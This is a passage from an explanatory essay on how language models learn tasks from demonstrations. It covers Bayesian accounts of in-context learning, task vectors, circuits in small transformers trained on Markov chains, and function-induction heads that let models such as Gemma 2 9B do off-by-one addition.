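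Recognising a known task roughly fits the stored-program reading, and learning a new one roughly fits the general-computation reading. But a model that recognises addition still has to add 4,817 and 2,956, and since it is unlikely to have memorised that sum, it needs a procedure that works for numbers in general. Evidence of recognition is therefore compatible with quite general computation in the later layers. Apparent learning can also be recognition of a broader kind. The model may have seen many texts in which arbitrary codes stand for categories, so it may only need to work out which category each code stands for.

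### Changing the labels

If a model uses only recognition, it makes no difference which label goes with which input. Pan and colleagues write this as

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

where x is the query, y is its label, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the demonstrated inputs and labels. The right-hand side contains the same inputs and labels as the left, but not the pairing. Pan and colleagues tested this on 16 classification datasets with three families of models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, which had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters:

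| Condition | Labels in the demonstrations | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct | Recognition and learning |
| Random | Real labels, assigned at random | Recognition |
| Abstract | Numbers, letters or symbols, matched to the real labels afresh for each prompt | Learning |

Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and demonstrations were added, and even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. Accuracy with abstract labels started low and rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. The improvement was smaller on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

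This is good evidence that large models use the pairing. But they learned fairly little, because they could already tell a good review from a bad one and only had to learn what to call each. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the models might be mapping the patterns back to concepts from training, which one could regard as an advanced form of recognition.

### The Bayesian account

The standard theory of task recognition predates function vectors and comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). A document usually keeps to one topic, style and format, so a model that predicts text well must infer these hidden properties, which Xie and colleagues call a concept, from the text it has read so far. In this account, when the model reads a prompt, it infers the concept that the demonstrations share. A post from the Stanford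 AI Lab describes this as "locating" a concept that the model acquired in training, which is close to Chollet's idea of looking up a program.

In Bayesian terms, the model starts with a prior probability for each rule, and the demonstrations turn it into a posterior probability:

p(rule | demonstrations) ∝ p(demonstrations | rule) × p(rule)

It then answers the query by averaging over the rules, weighting each by its posterior. Suppose it considers only three rules for numbers and has met doubling most often in training. The first demonstration is 2 → 4, which all three rules fit, and the second is 3 → 6:

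| Rule | Prior | After 2 → 4 | After 3 → 6 | Answer to "5 →" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 50% | 50% | 100% | 10 |
| Add two | 30% | 30% | 0% | 7 |
| Square | 20% | 20% | 0% | 25 |

After one demonstration, the model has no more information about the task than before and assigns "10" a probability of 50%. The second demonstration rules out adding two, which would give 5, and squaring, which would give 9. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), which continues this line of work, includes a check on whether the demonstrations fit only one concept.

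A more realistic model would allow for mistakes in the prompt. If, under each rule, it assigns a probability of 90% to the right output and 1% to each of ten wrong outputs, then doubling has a posterior of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.003 + 0.002), or about 98.9%, after both demonstrations.

If the second demonstration is instead 3 → 7, the rule might be "triple and subtract two", but that isn't on the list. All three listed rules make 3 → 7 equally unlikely, so the posterior stays at 50%, 30% and 20%. More demonstrations of the same rule wouldn't help, because Bayesian updating can't raise a rule's probability from zero.

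If the prior instead covered every rule of the form "multiply by a and add b", two demonstrations would be enough to find a = 3 and b = −2, even if training had never included that pair of numbers. The Bayesian account can therefore describe retrieval, if the prior covers a short list of rules, or learning, if it covers a broad enough family.

To test their theory, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset called GINC. Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned from demonstrations when trained on it. The experiments also reproduced some oddities of large models, such as sensitivity to the order of the demonstrations and, in some cases, better performance with none than with a few. The results with random labels fit the theory too, because the inputs and format, as well as the labels, provide evidence about the task.

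Researchers disagree about whether language models update like this. A Bayesian learner's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, a condition known as the martingale property. In the example, the model gives "double" 50% after one demonstration. By its own predictions, the next one is equally likely to raise this to 100% or lower it to 0%, which averages to 50%. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this condition, but also work that found their behaviour consistent with Bayesian learning. A violation rules out exact Bayesian inference, but a model could still approximate it.

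### Two circuits in models trained on Markov chains

Nobody can list the rules available to a language model, so researchers have trained small transformers on tasks they can count. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) used Markov chains as the tasks. Each chain has ten states and a table of 100 probabilities, one for each pair of current and next states. They drew K tables at random, kept them fixed, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences generated from them. The model gets no label for the chain that produced a sequence.

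The model could succeed by recognising the chain and using a table stored in its weights, or by counting what has followed the current state so far. Recognition gives good predictions from a shorter sequence but fails on chains outside the training set, while counting works on any chain.

Gibson and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each strategy by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. The recognition circuit works in four steps:

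1. The first attention layer copies in the previous state, so each position holds a pair of neighbouring states.
2. The first feed-forward network turns each pair into a vector.
3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The average is the task vector.
4. The second feed-forward network combines the task vector with the current state and predicts the next one.

In symbols, with sₙ for the current state,

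φₙ = (1 / n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) and prediction = ψ(sₙ, φₙ)

where λ is step 2, φ is the task vector and ψ is step 4. Step 2 has to be non-linear. Averaging a linear function of the pairs would record only how often each state occurred and lose the information about which followed which.

One test of this account used a model trained on 128 chains. When the task vector from one chain's sequence was patched into another's, the model predicted the next state using the first chain's table and the second sequence's current state. This is a small-scale version of putting an antonym vector into "wet →" and getting "dry".

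Gibson and colleagues also tested whether the vector contains a compressed summary of the transitions in the sequence or a posterior over the known chains. They trained linear decoders to recover each from the vector and compared the results with those from vectors optimised for one purpose or the other. The task vectors were never especially good at conveying the transition statistics, but they were good at identifying the chain when K was small enough for the size of the model. They concluded that the vector encodes the posterior, as the Bayesian account would predict.

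The counting circuit is a version of the induction head and uses no summary of the task as a whole. As in the induction head, its first attention layer copies in the previous state. Its second layer averages the states that followed every earlier occurrence of the current one. If state 3 has been followed by state 7 six times and by state 2 four times, the circuit gives state 7 a probability of 60% and state 2 a probability of 40%.

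Which circuit the model ended up with depended mainly on the number of chains:

| Chains in training | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The model recognises chains and never develops the counting circuit |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The model first counts, then switches to recognition if training continues long enough |
| More than about 7,000 | The model keeps counting |

The lower threshold arises because the counting and memorising circuits compete, and whichever predicts better early on gets most of the further training. The counting circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the counting circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the model the chain's identity, the threshold rose tenfold. In *Investigating the Pre-Training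 Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) likewise found that recognition and learning compete while language models train, and that stronger competition went with worse in-context learning.

The upper threshold seems to be a storage limit. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated it from shorter training runs, and another method put it at about 5,000. In a simplified version of the recognition circuit, the main constraints were the length of the task vector and how well the last feed-forward network could turn it into the right table. Removing one layer from that network cut the number of chains the model could handle by a factor of ten.

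A task vector can hold the content of a new task, so its presence is not necessarily a sign of recognition. The simplified circuit has no induction head and has to send everything through the task vector. With enough training chains and a vector of at least about 100 entries, one for each probability in the table, it also made near-optimal predictions for new chains. With few training chains, though, the model relied on stored tables even when the vector had enough room for the statistics.

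A single model can also use both strategies. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong gave three common tasks 90% of the training data and split the rest among many rare ones. On the common tasks, the model's internal state was close to a weighted mixture of three task vectors, and the weights tracked the Bayesian posterior. (This mixes whole tasks, unlike the conjecture that a task vector is itself a blend of demonstrations.) On tasks from outside the training set, the relevant activity lay in directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. Suppressing either set of directions in the Markov-chain model had very different effects:

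| Suppressed directions | Benefit of context lost on common chains | Benefit of context lost on new chains |
|---|---|---|
| Task-vector directions | 132% | 13% |
| Nearly perpendicular directions | 2% | 99.6% |

A loss above 100% means the model did worse than it would have without any context. This is strong evidence that the model used largely separate mechanisms to recognise familiar chains and to handle new ones.

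### How task vectors form in training

A model can learn in context without forming an extractable vector. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small models on tasks such as linear regression, where each output is a weighted sum of six input numbers and the weights define the task. They drew new weights from a continuous range for every prompt, so the model couldn't have stored a program for each set of weights.

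In a three-layer model, they copied a vector from a prompt with demonstrations into one without any. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing, and it was somewhat lower when the model was given the demonstrations themselves. The vector must have held much information about weights that were almost certainly not in the model's training data. This fits Hendel and colleagues' comparison with the parameters of a linear classifier better than it fits a list of stored tasks. But the model had been trained on millions of prompts from the same family, so only the specific weights were new.

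When Yang, Lin and colleagues made their models deeper, the task information spread over several layers. In an eight-layer model, inserting the vector gave results barely better than guessing, even though the model could still use demonstrations. In some settings, the vector was clearest around the fourth demonstration and became harder to extract with more. Failing to extract a task vector is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't inferred the task.

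The prompt's format also mattered. Task vectors formed only when the prompt began with a special placeholder token and had nothing between each input and its output. When a separator stood between them, as the arrow does in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, the researchers found no sign of a task vector. They suggest that a language model can use the arrow's familiar meaning to determine where to collect task information, but that the arrow has no such meaning for a newly trained model.

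Adding a second term to the training objective could also make a vector form. Besides predicting outputs from demonstrations, the model had to predict them from a query and a vector inserted at a chosen layer. If that layer was in the middle of the model or later, the vector worked almost as well as the demonstrations. Accuracy with demonstrations stayed about the same on ordinary prompts and improved on some unusual ones, notably those where the rule changed partway through.

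### From small models to language models

The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 chains won't carry over to language models. They depend on the size of the network and on the data, in which every chain was equally common. A language model's training text has no countable list of tasks, and some tasks occur far more often than others. The text probably includes opposites and translations many thousands of times and some other relations only once or twice. If language models behave like the small models, they might recognise the common tasks and work out the rare ones from context.

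Yan and colleagues found some direct support for this in 12 language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using word tasks from Todd and colleagues. With more demonstrations, the models' internal states moved towards the vector for the right task. When they applied an unnatural transformation to the words or answers, the states stayed nearly perpendicular to the known task vectors, except in Gemma 3 4B.

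In another test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct received statements from one of three personas. The weight on that persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128, much as a posterior probability would.

These tests were observational, however. Most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any few chosen directions, so the result for altered tasks could mean that the states had little to do with the three known tasks. The researchers ruled out this explanation in their small models by suppressing the directions, but haven't done so in language models.

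Some kinds of structure may not produce task vectors. When Yan and colleagues hid strings of balanced brackets in random sequences, a small model tracked the full history of brackets instead of compressing it into a summary. Ordinary text and code also contain nested structure, so the division between recognising and counting may not hold for every in-context task.

### Recognition and learning heads

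Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities in individual attention heads. They tested six language models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, mainly on classification. They defined recognition more narrowly than Pan and colleagues did, as finding the set of possible labels.

They scored each head by comparing its output with the labels' unembedding vectors. A recognition head pushes the output strongly towards the labels as a group, while a learning head pushes it towards the correct label over the others. For a film review, a recognition head would make both "positive" and "negative" more likely than "banana", and a learning head would help make the correct label more likely than the other.

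In Llama 3 8B, disabling the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the same proportion of learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%. Recognition heads overlapped heavily with induction heads and attended more to the demonstrated labels, while learning heads attended mostly to the query.

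The division seems real, but "learning" may be the wrong name for the second group. A head that favours "positive" after a good review could be using knowledge of sentiment from training. A better test is to replace the labels with arbitrary ones, such as "0" and "1", so that the model needs the demonstrations to know what each label means. Disabling the learning heads still hurt performance, which suggests that they do help apply a mapping from the prompt. But disabling the recognition heads now had little effect, which the researchers attribute to the changed set of labels. That explanation is a little hard to reconcile with their finding that recognition heads are fairly consistent across datasets.

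The two groups of heads also produced different task vectors. When Yang, Cho and Inoue added the recognition heads' outputs to zero-shot prompts, classification accuracy rose to about the level the model reached with demonstrations. The learning heads' outputs worked better for writing short film reviews with a given sentiment, a task that has no fixed set of answers. A vector's success at classification may therefore show only that it indicates which words are acceptable answers.

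### Tasks that vary along a few directions

Selecting a task and learning one could also be the same process. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, consider a family of tasks that differ in only a few ways. Suppose that a rule could in principle use 100 input numbers, but every task in the family depends on just two. A learner that doesn't know this has to estimate 100 weights from the demonstrations, while one that does has to estimate two. In general,

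w = Uβ

where w is the full list of weights, U is a fixed set of directions and β is the short list of numbers that distinguishes one task from another. Training would supply U and the demonstrations would determine β. A particular β could be new to the model even though every direction in U was familiar, so the demonstrations would teach a new task by selecting a point in a space the model already had. For simple linear models, Tang and colleagues proved that the main error in estimating β depends on the number of these directions instead of the total number of inputs.

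They then looked for such a space in Llama 3 8B, using 34 factual relations such as country to capital. They ran each query twice, once with 12 consistent demonstrations and once with corrupted ones, and patched part of the final token's state from the good run into the bad one at layer 30:

| What they patched | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% |
| All 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% |
| 73 task-related dimensions | 60.5% |
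| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% |

With consistent demonstrations and no patching, accuracy was 66.0%, so the 73 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the difference. In a separate test, swapping in the same kind of subspace from another relation made the model follow that relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random directions. Adding demonstrations made the estimated position in the subspace depend less on which examples the prompt contained, with most of the change occurring between one demonstration and four.

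The experiment is weaker evidence about tasks than these figures suggest, because both runs used the same query. By layer 30 of a 32-layer model, the state from the good run may already contain the answer. The swaps have the same problem, since the inserted state came from a run on the same entity. Patching was also ineffective before about layer 15 and worked best near the end, where one would expect to find the answer. Repeating the test with different queries in the two runs would show how much of the effect comes from the task.

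Even if that test succeeded, factual relations could only show that a model can locate a task within a space it learned in training. Showing that demonstrations can teach a task outside that space requires a rule that training is unlikely to have covered, such as addition in which every answer is one too high.

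## What happens on tasks the model has probably never seen

Training data contains a huge amount of correct arithmetic and presumably very little in which every answer is one too high. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, used this as a test of whether demonstrations can teach a rule. They gave language models prompts like this:

> 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* studies off-by-one addition, using prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?". A model that learns the rule should answer 7, and one that just recognises addition should answer 6. The researchers call the mechanism they found behind the right answers function induction.

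### Results in six models

Ye and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 14B. They wrote 100 test prompts with up to 32 demonstrations each, using numbers from 0 to 999. No demonstration had the same answer as the query. Otherwise, if the query's answer were 7, an induction head could have copied it from a demonstration such as "2+4=7" without the model learning anything about the rule.

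All six models improved with more demonstrations, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight. On single-digit numbers, Gemma 2 9B got 33% right with four demonstrations and 86% with 16. When the researchers lifted the ban on repeated answers and made sure the right answer appeared among the demonstrations, Mistral and Gemma did better, so these two models probably copy when they can.

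Ye and colleagues say that off-by-one addition is probably absent from the training data or very rare in it, but nobody can check that it is absent. They mention puzzles and riddles as related material that might have helped the model.

### Path patching

Activation patching shows whether a component matters, but the change it makes spreads through all the later layers. Path patching limits the change to one route, which shows which components pass information to which. For this task, it works as follows:

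1. Run the model on the off-by-one prompt and on an ordinary prompt, "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=", and save the internal states from both runs.
2. In the off-by-one run, replace one attention head's output with its output from the ordinary run.
3. Let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the final output or one of the inputs to a later head.
4. See whether the model's answer moves from 7 back towards 6.

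To measure the movement, Ye and colleagues take the score (logit) for 6 minus the score for 7, which they call F. The effect of a patch is

r = (F after the patch − F off-by-one) / (F off-by-one − F ordinary)

In Gemma, F averaged 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on off-by-one prompts. A patch that raised F from −1.26 to 2.96 would undo half the effect of the off-by-one demonstrations, giving r = 4.22 / −8.43, or about −50%. An r of −100% would mean the model was back to ordinary addition.

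The researchers first looked for heads that directly changed the output by more than 2%, and then for heads that supplied information to those heads.

### The circuit in Gemma 2 9B

They found 18 heads, out of 672 in the model, and sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Heads | Layers (numbered 0 to 41) | What they attend to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 8 | 29 to 38 | From each demonstrated answer, the "=" before it | Register that the answer is unexpected |
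| Function-induction heads | 6 | 25 to 39 | From the last "=", the demonstrated answers | Carry "+1" to the query |
| Consolidation heads | 4 | 40 and 41 | Mainly the current token | Finalise the output |

At the "=" in "1+1=", the model has already predicted 2, but the next token is 3. The previous-token heads attend from the 3 back to the "=" and record the mismatch. At the last "=", the model predicts 6. The function-induction heads then retrieve the mismatches stored at the earlier answers and add "+1", and the consolidation heads compare 6 with 7.

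An ordinary induction circuit has the same two-part structure, but its later heads retrieve a token to copy. In function induction, the later heads retrieve the relation between the expected answer and the actual one, so the model can apply that relation to a sum whose answer appears nowhere in the prompt.

Logit lens results also suggest that the model adds first and adjusts afterwards. The scores for 6 and 7 began to differ noticeably between the ordinary and off-by-one runs after layer 25, and the strongest shift towards 7 came after layer 38.

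The account is still incomplete. When Ye and colleagues tested the consolidation heads separately, their combined effect favoured the unadjusted answer, and the researchers don't fully understand why these heads exist. One of the function-induction heads is in layer 25, below all the previous-token heads, so it must get its information some other way. The 18 heads alone also recovered only 78.4% of the effect, leaving F at 0.56, so on average the circuit still slightly favoured 6. Adding six more heads raised the recovery to 89%.

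### Removing the function-induction heads

With 16 demonstrations, Gemma got 86% of off-by-one sums right. Ye and colleagues then ablated the six function-induction heads by replacing their outputs with the ones they produce during ordinary addition. Gemma gave the ordinary answer every time, so its off-by-one accuracy fell to 0%. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

Setting the heads' outputs to zero, or to their average on ordinary sums, gave the same result, so the result doesn't depend on the replacement outputs carrying an instruction to add normally. The model therefore needs these heads for the "+1" but can add well without them.

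The researchers found similar heads in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Without these heads, all three models went back to ordinary addition. In Llama 2 7B, the heads' combined effect was closer to "+2" than "+1", which may be why that model got only 6% of single-digit sums right.

### How the heads divide up "+1"

To see what each head contributes, Ye and colleagues took its output from off-by-one prompts and added it to a prompt that asks for no arithmetic:

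> 2=2, 3=

Normally the model answers 3. These are the effects of four of the heads on a query x:

| Head | Effect | When x is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 39, head 7 | Promotes x + 1 | 4 becomes more likely |
| Layer 32, head 1 | Promotes digits greater than x | 4 to 9 become more likely |
| Layer 24, head 9 | Suppresses x | 3 becomes less likely |
| Layer 28, head 6 | Suppresses x − 1 | 2 becomes less likely |

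The last two are among three weaker heads that the 2% threshold had excluded. Neither suppressing 3 nor promoting every number above it amounts to adding one, but when the researchers summed the outputs of all nine heads, the model's preferred answer became x + 1.

Some of these contributions change with the rule. The head in layer 25 mostly produces shifts of two in either direction, and it helps with shifts of one by suppressing x. Other heads, such as the one in layer 24, suppress x whatever the shift. So the model builds "+1" from pieces, some of which it also uses for "+2" and "−1", rather than storing it as a self-contained item in one place.

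Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, found a shared code of this kind in a simpler task. They gave Llama 3 8B Instruct five demonstrations such as "5 → 8, 1 → 4", where the rule is to add a constant k between 1 and 30. Three of the model's 1,024 heads carried most of the information about k. A function vector that combined these heads' outputs with task-independent averages from 30 other heads gave the model 79% accuracy without demonstrations, compared with 87% when it had demonstrations. Removing the information about k from the three heads in prompts with demonstrations halved accuracy to 43%.

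Each head represented k in six dimensions. Four dimensions tracked the units digit with functions that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and the other two tracked the overall size. A function that repeats every 10 numbers has the same value for 7, 17 and 27, so "+7" and "+17" share part of their representation. This looks more like one adjustable setting than 30 separate programs, although the model must have seen all of these sums in training.

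### Different heads from those behind function vectors

The function-induction heads seem to do the same job as function-vector heads, carrying information about the task from the demonstrations to the query, but they are different heads. In Llama 2 7B, the ten function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues ranked highest in 2023 are in layers 9 to 16, and the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. Ye and colleagues suggest that function induction is a version of the same general mechanism and appears in late layers when a task has a second step that depends on the result of the first.

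Hu and colleagues' results fit that suggestion. The three heads they studied are in layers 13 and 15 of Llama 3 8B Instruct, while Ye and colleagues found function-induction heads in layers 23 and 26 of the base version of the same model. Both sets carry a number to add, but in Hu and colleagues' task the addition is the only step. Llama 3 may therefore have at least two places for storing how much to add, and a result about one may not apply to the other. In particular, the success on off-by-one addition can't show that the function vector for antonyms would work for an unfamiliar task.

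### Reuse in other tasks

If the heads were specific to wrong sums, they shouldn't matter for anything else. Ye and colleagues tested them on four further tasks:

- Off-by-k addition uses other offsets, so an off-by-two prompt might contain "4+3=9".
- Shifted multiple choice uses exam questions on subjects such as government and psychology, with every answer moved on by one letter, so that B becomes C.
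- The Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on. With a shift of two, "c" becomes "e".
- Base-8 addition keeps the usual symbols but carries at eight instead of ten.

Gemma could do all four to some extent. Removing the six heads made it much worse at each altered task and pushed it back towards the ordinary version, such as giving the true answer to an exam question. It kept some ability with letters, with 12% accuracy on shifted multiple choice and 36% on the cipher. When the researchers also removed the three weaker heads, both figures fell to about zero.

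However, Gemma did well on the cipher only for shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. Its success at 13 is suspicious because that shift is ROT13, which people have long used on internet forums to hide spoilers and punchlines, so the training data must contain plenty of it. A model that worked out any shift from the demonstrations shouldn't manage 13 and fail at 4. In off-by-k addition, larger offsets were also harder in general. Gemma did well on offsets of ten, though, perhaps because it reads numbers one digit at a time and adding ten changes only the tens digit.

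### Why base-8 addition fails

Base 8 has no digits above 7. In 13+35, the units add up to eight, so one writes 0 and carries 1, which gives 50. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model first adds in base 10 and then tries to correct the result. Which correction it needs depends on the units digits, so they tested 100 prompts for each of three cases, with 32 demonstrations per prompt:

| Units digits add up to | Example | Base-10 answer | Base-8 answer | Model kept the base-10 digits | Model made the right adjustment |
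|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60+16 | 76 | 76 | 93 | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | 13+35 | 48 | 50 | 68 | 16 |
| 10 or more | 25+16 | 41 | 43 | 83 | 14 |

In the first case, no adjustment is needed, but the model made one anyway in 7 of the 100 prompts. In the second, both digits have to change, but in another 16 prompts the model changed only the first. With the function-induction heads removed, the model kept the base-10 digits in all 300 prompts, so the adjustments come from these heads.

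In both cases that need an adjustment, the right answer is the base-10 answer plus two, so 48 becomes 50 and 41 becomes 43. The full rule is to add two if the units digits add up to eight or more, and otherwise leave the sum alone. Gemma can pick up "+2" from demonstrations, but it mostly fails to learn the condition. Ye and colleagues suggest that the condition may count as a further step, and that the model can't infer two new steps at once.

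Overall accuracy would hide this failure. Of the 64 possible pairs of units digits in base 8, 36 add up to 7 or less. If all pairs were equally common, a model that ignored the demonstrations and added in base 10 would get about 56% right, and Gemma would get about 59%.

Bases may also be hard because models are bad at converting numbers between them, even when told the rule. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested models on nine altered versions of arithmetic, such as adding a constant to every result, reversing the digits, or converting the answer to another base. On base conversion, Qwen2.5 72B got 36.0% right from 512 examples and only 43.6% when the prompt also stated the rule, so it was bad at carrying out the conversion as well as discovering it. On reversing digits, stating the rule raised accuracy from 24.9% to 85.3%, so the model could follow that rule but couldn't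 find it from the examples.

Larger models do much better at finding rules. GPT-5's average over the nine versions rose from 19.8% with no examples to 87.7% with 512. The first figure is about what ordinary arithmetic scores by coincidence. But the models in these tests wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the results don't show what a single forward pass can do.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that familiar symbols make the task harder. When "+" stood for another operation, such as multiplication, Qwen2.5 72B scored 44.5% with 512 examples. When a meaningless letter stood for the operation, so that 5+4 became "5 A 4", it scored 99.6%. Both tasks require the model to infer which operation a symbol stands for, but only the first requires it to override the symbol's usual meaning. Some failures on altered arithmetic may therefore come from strong associations learned in training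 rather than an inability to learn the new mapping. The letter version is also easy to describe as retrieval, because the model has to match a new name to an operation it learned in training.

### Whether a new combination of known parts is new

Off-by-one addition is close to the evidence a supporter of the general-computation reading would hope to find. Given an unfamiliar task, the model compares the answers it predicted with those in the examples, extracts the difference and applies it to a new sum. It does this in a single forward pass, using heads that also work for letters and exam answers. Some evidence suggests that models combine steps in other tasks too. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports that on tasks with two linked steps, small sets of heads first infer the intermediate item and then use it to find the answer.

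The stored-program reply is that only the pairing is new. Addition is certainly stored, and "+1" must be among the most common functions in any text, since it is how people count. The pattern of failures supports this reply. Small shifts work better than large ones, ROT13 works when most other large shifts don't, and conditional rules mostly fail. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* provides similar evidence. In that study, a circuit for following abstract patterns already worked before the model could do the task well, and copying in activity from prompts with more examples raised accuracy on prompts with no demonstrations from 1% to 56%. The demonstrations seem to supply input to an existing mechanism. But a general mechanism for learning rules would also have to be in the weights beforehand, so this result fits both views.

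Blending might even produce the "+1". In an appendix, Ye and colleagues describe training a three-layer transformer on a mixture of ordinary addition and sums with answers that were two too high. It then got 75.7% of off-by-one sums right without having trained on any, but only 16.0% and 10.6% on the two tasks it had trained on. It had apparently averaged them, so interpolation can give correct answers on a new task. But this is a poor model of what Llama 3 does, because the small transformer couldn't infer from the demonstrations which of its two tasks to do, while Llama 3 8B learns different offsets from different prompts.

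Pairing skills is also harder than the phrase "only the pairing is new" suggests. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5 1.5B, every skill worked 100% of the time alone, but the median accuracy for pairs of skills was 0%, and no pair reached 10%. That model is small, and the researchers trained the skills separately instead of demonstrating them in a prompt. Still, a model can have both skills and be unable to combine them, so the stored-program reading has to explain how Gemma can attach a shift to addition and also to exam questions.

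Part of the disagreement is about which recombinations count as novel. Some must, or no computer program would be new, but if all of them did, a poem about a tractor in the style of Shakespeare would settle the argument. Chollet treats recombining programs at test time as real adaptation, but he credits it to long chains of reasoning, and here a small amount of it happens in one pass. If one has to choose, I think the fairest description is that these models can attach a familiar adjustment to a familiar task, which is more than looking up a program for the whole task but much less than learning an arbitrary function.

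### A result that would separate the readings

A better test would require controlling the training data. Suppose researchers trained a model on ordinary addition and, separately, on shifting numbers by one to five. They would never combine the two tasks in training, and they would remove every example of a shift larger than five, including sums that amount to such a shift. They could then show the model examples of two new tasks, addition with answers three too high and addition with answers nine too high. If the model succeeded only on the first, that would mean it can combine stored functions but can't form new ones. If it also succeeded on the second in a single pass, neither retrieval nor blending could easily explain the result, because nine lies outside the range of shifts it had stored. Failure on both would suggest that combining functions is a skill that needs training.

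Removing larger shifts while keeping addition would be awkward, since 3+9 is also a shift by nine. An invented operation with no such overlap would work better, and there are already experiments of roughly this kind. In 2024, He, Doshi and colleagues, in *Learning to grok*, trained small transformers on tasks of the form

z = ax + by (mod 29)

where "mod 29" means the remainder after dividing by 29. Each choice of a and b is a different task, which gives 841 in all, and the prompt shows values of x, y and z without stating a or b. The researchers trained on some of the tasks and tested on others. With few training tasks, the model matched each prompt to a task it had memorised. With 256 or more, a six-layer model could solve tasks it had never seen, although at exactly 256 this ability faded again with longer training.

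A four-layer model solved the new tasks by combining demonstrations. Suppose the prompt shows that x = 1, y = 2 gives 18 and that x = 1, y = 1 gives 12, and the query is x = 3, y = 5. Twice the first input plus the second equals the query:

2 × (1, 2) + (1, 1) = (3, 5)

so the answer is 2 × 18 + 12 = 48, which leaves a remainder of 19. This works for any a and b, and the model needs no stored program for the particular pair. (Here both are 6, and 6 × 3 + 6 × 5 is indeed 48.) Blending the answers to two memorised tasks would not usually give the right answer to a third.

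Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, removed another kind of stored knowledge. They trained transformers on arithmetic in which what each symbol stood for changed from sequence to sequence, so the models couldn't store a symbol's meaning in its embedding. The models became almost perfect at this task and handled algebraic structures absent from their training.

Like the counting circuit in the Markov-chain models, these procedures work on new tasks, so the strict stored-program reading can't be true of all transformers. But in both cases, the models were trained on many closely related tasks, which rewarded this kind of procedure. Training on ordinary text may or may not reward it, and Gemma's trouble with base 8 suggests that Gemma's training did not do so for rules with conditions.

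## Whether task vectors can be added and blended

When given demonstrations, Gemma added a "+1" step to ordinary addition. Researchers have also tried to combine tasks themselves, by adding or averaging the vectors. If function vectors belong to a system of composable functions, adding the vectors for simple tasks should produce a vector for a more complicated one. If a model is a continuous database of programs, as Chollet proposes, a vector halfway between two tasks should produce sensible intermediate behavior.

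### Building one task from three others

Todd and colleagues tried addition on tasks that take a list, such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France":

| Task | Correct output |
|---|---|
| First-Copy | Italy |
| First-Capital | Rome |
| Last-Copy | France |
| Last-Capital | Paris |

They extracted function vectors for the first three tasks and used them to calculate a vector for the fourth:

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

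To see why this might work, suppose that each vector is the sum of a part for the position (F for first, L for last) and a part for what to do with the item (C for copying it, K for naming its capital). Then

(L + C) + (F + K) − (F + C) = L + K

and everything about "first" and "copy" cancels out. The arithmetic is the same as in king − man + woman, with functions in place of words. If the parts interact, so that K is different at the end of a list from what it is at the beginning, the cancellation leaves an error.

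Todd and colleagues built eight tasks this way. These are GPT-J's results on all queries, including those it got wrong with demonstrations:

| Task, applied to the last item | Ten demonstrations | Vector extracted for this task | Summed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
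| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

On the capital-city task, the summed vector did nearly twice as well as ten demonstrations and four times as well as the vector extracted from prompts for that task. GPT-J could evidently name the last country's capital much more often than it did when given demonstrations.

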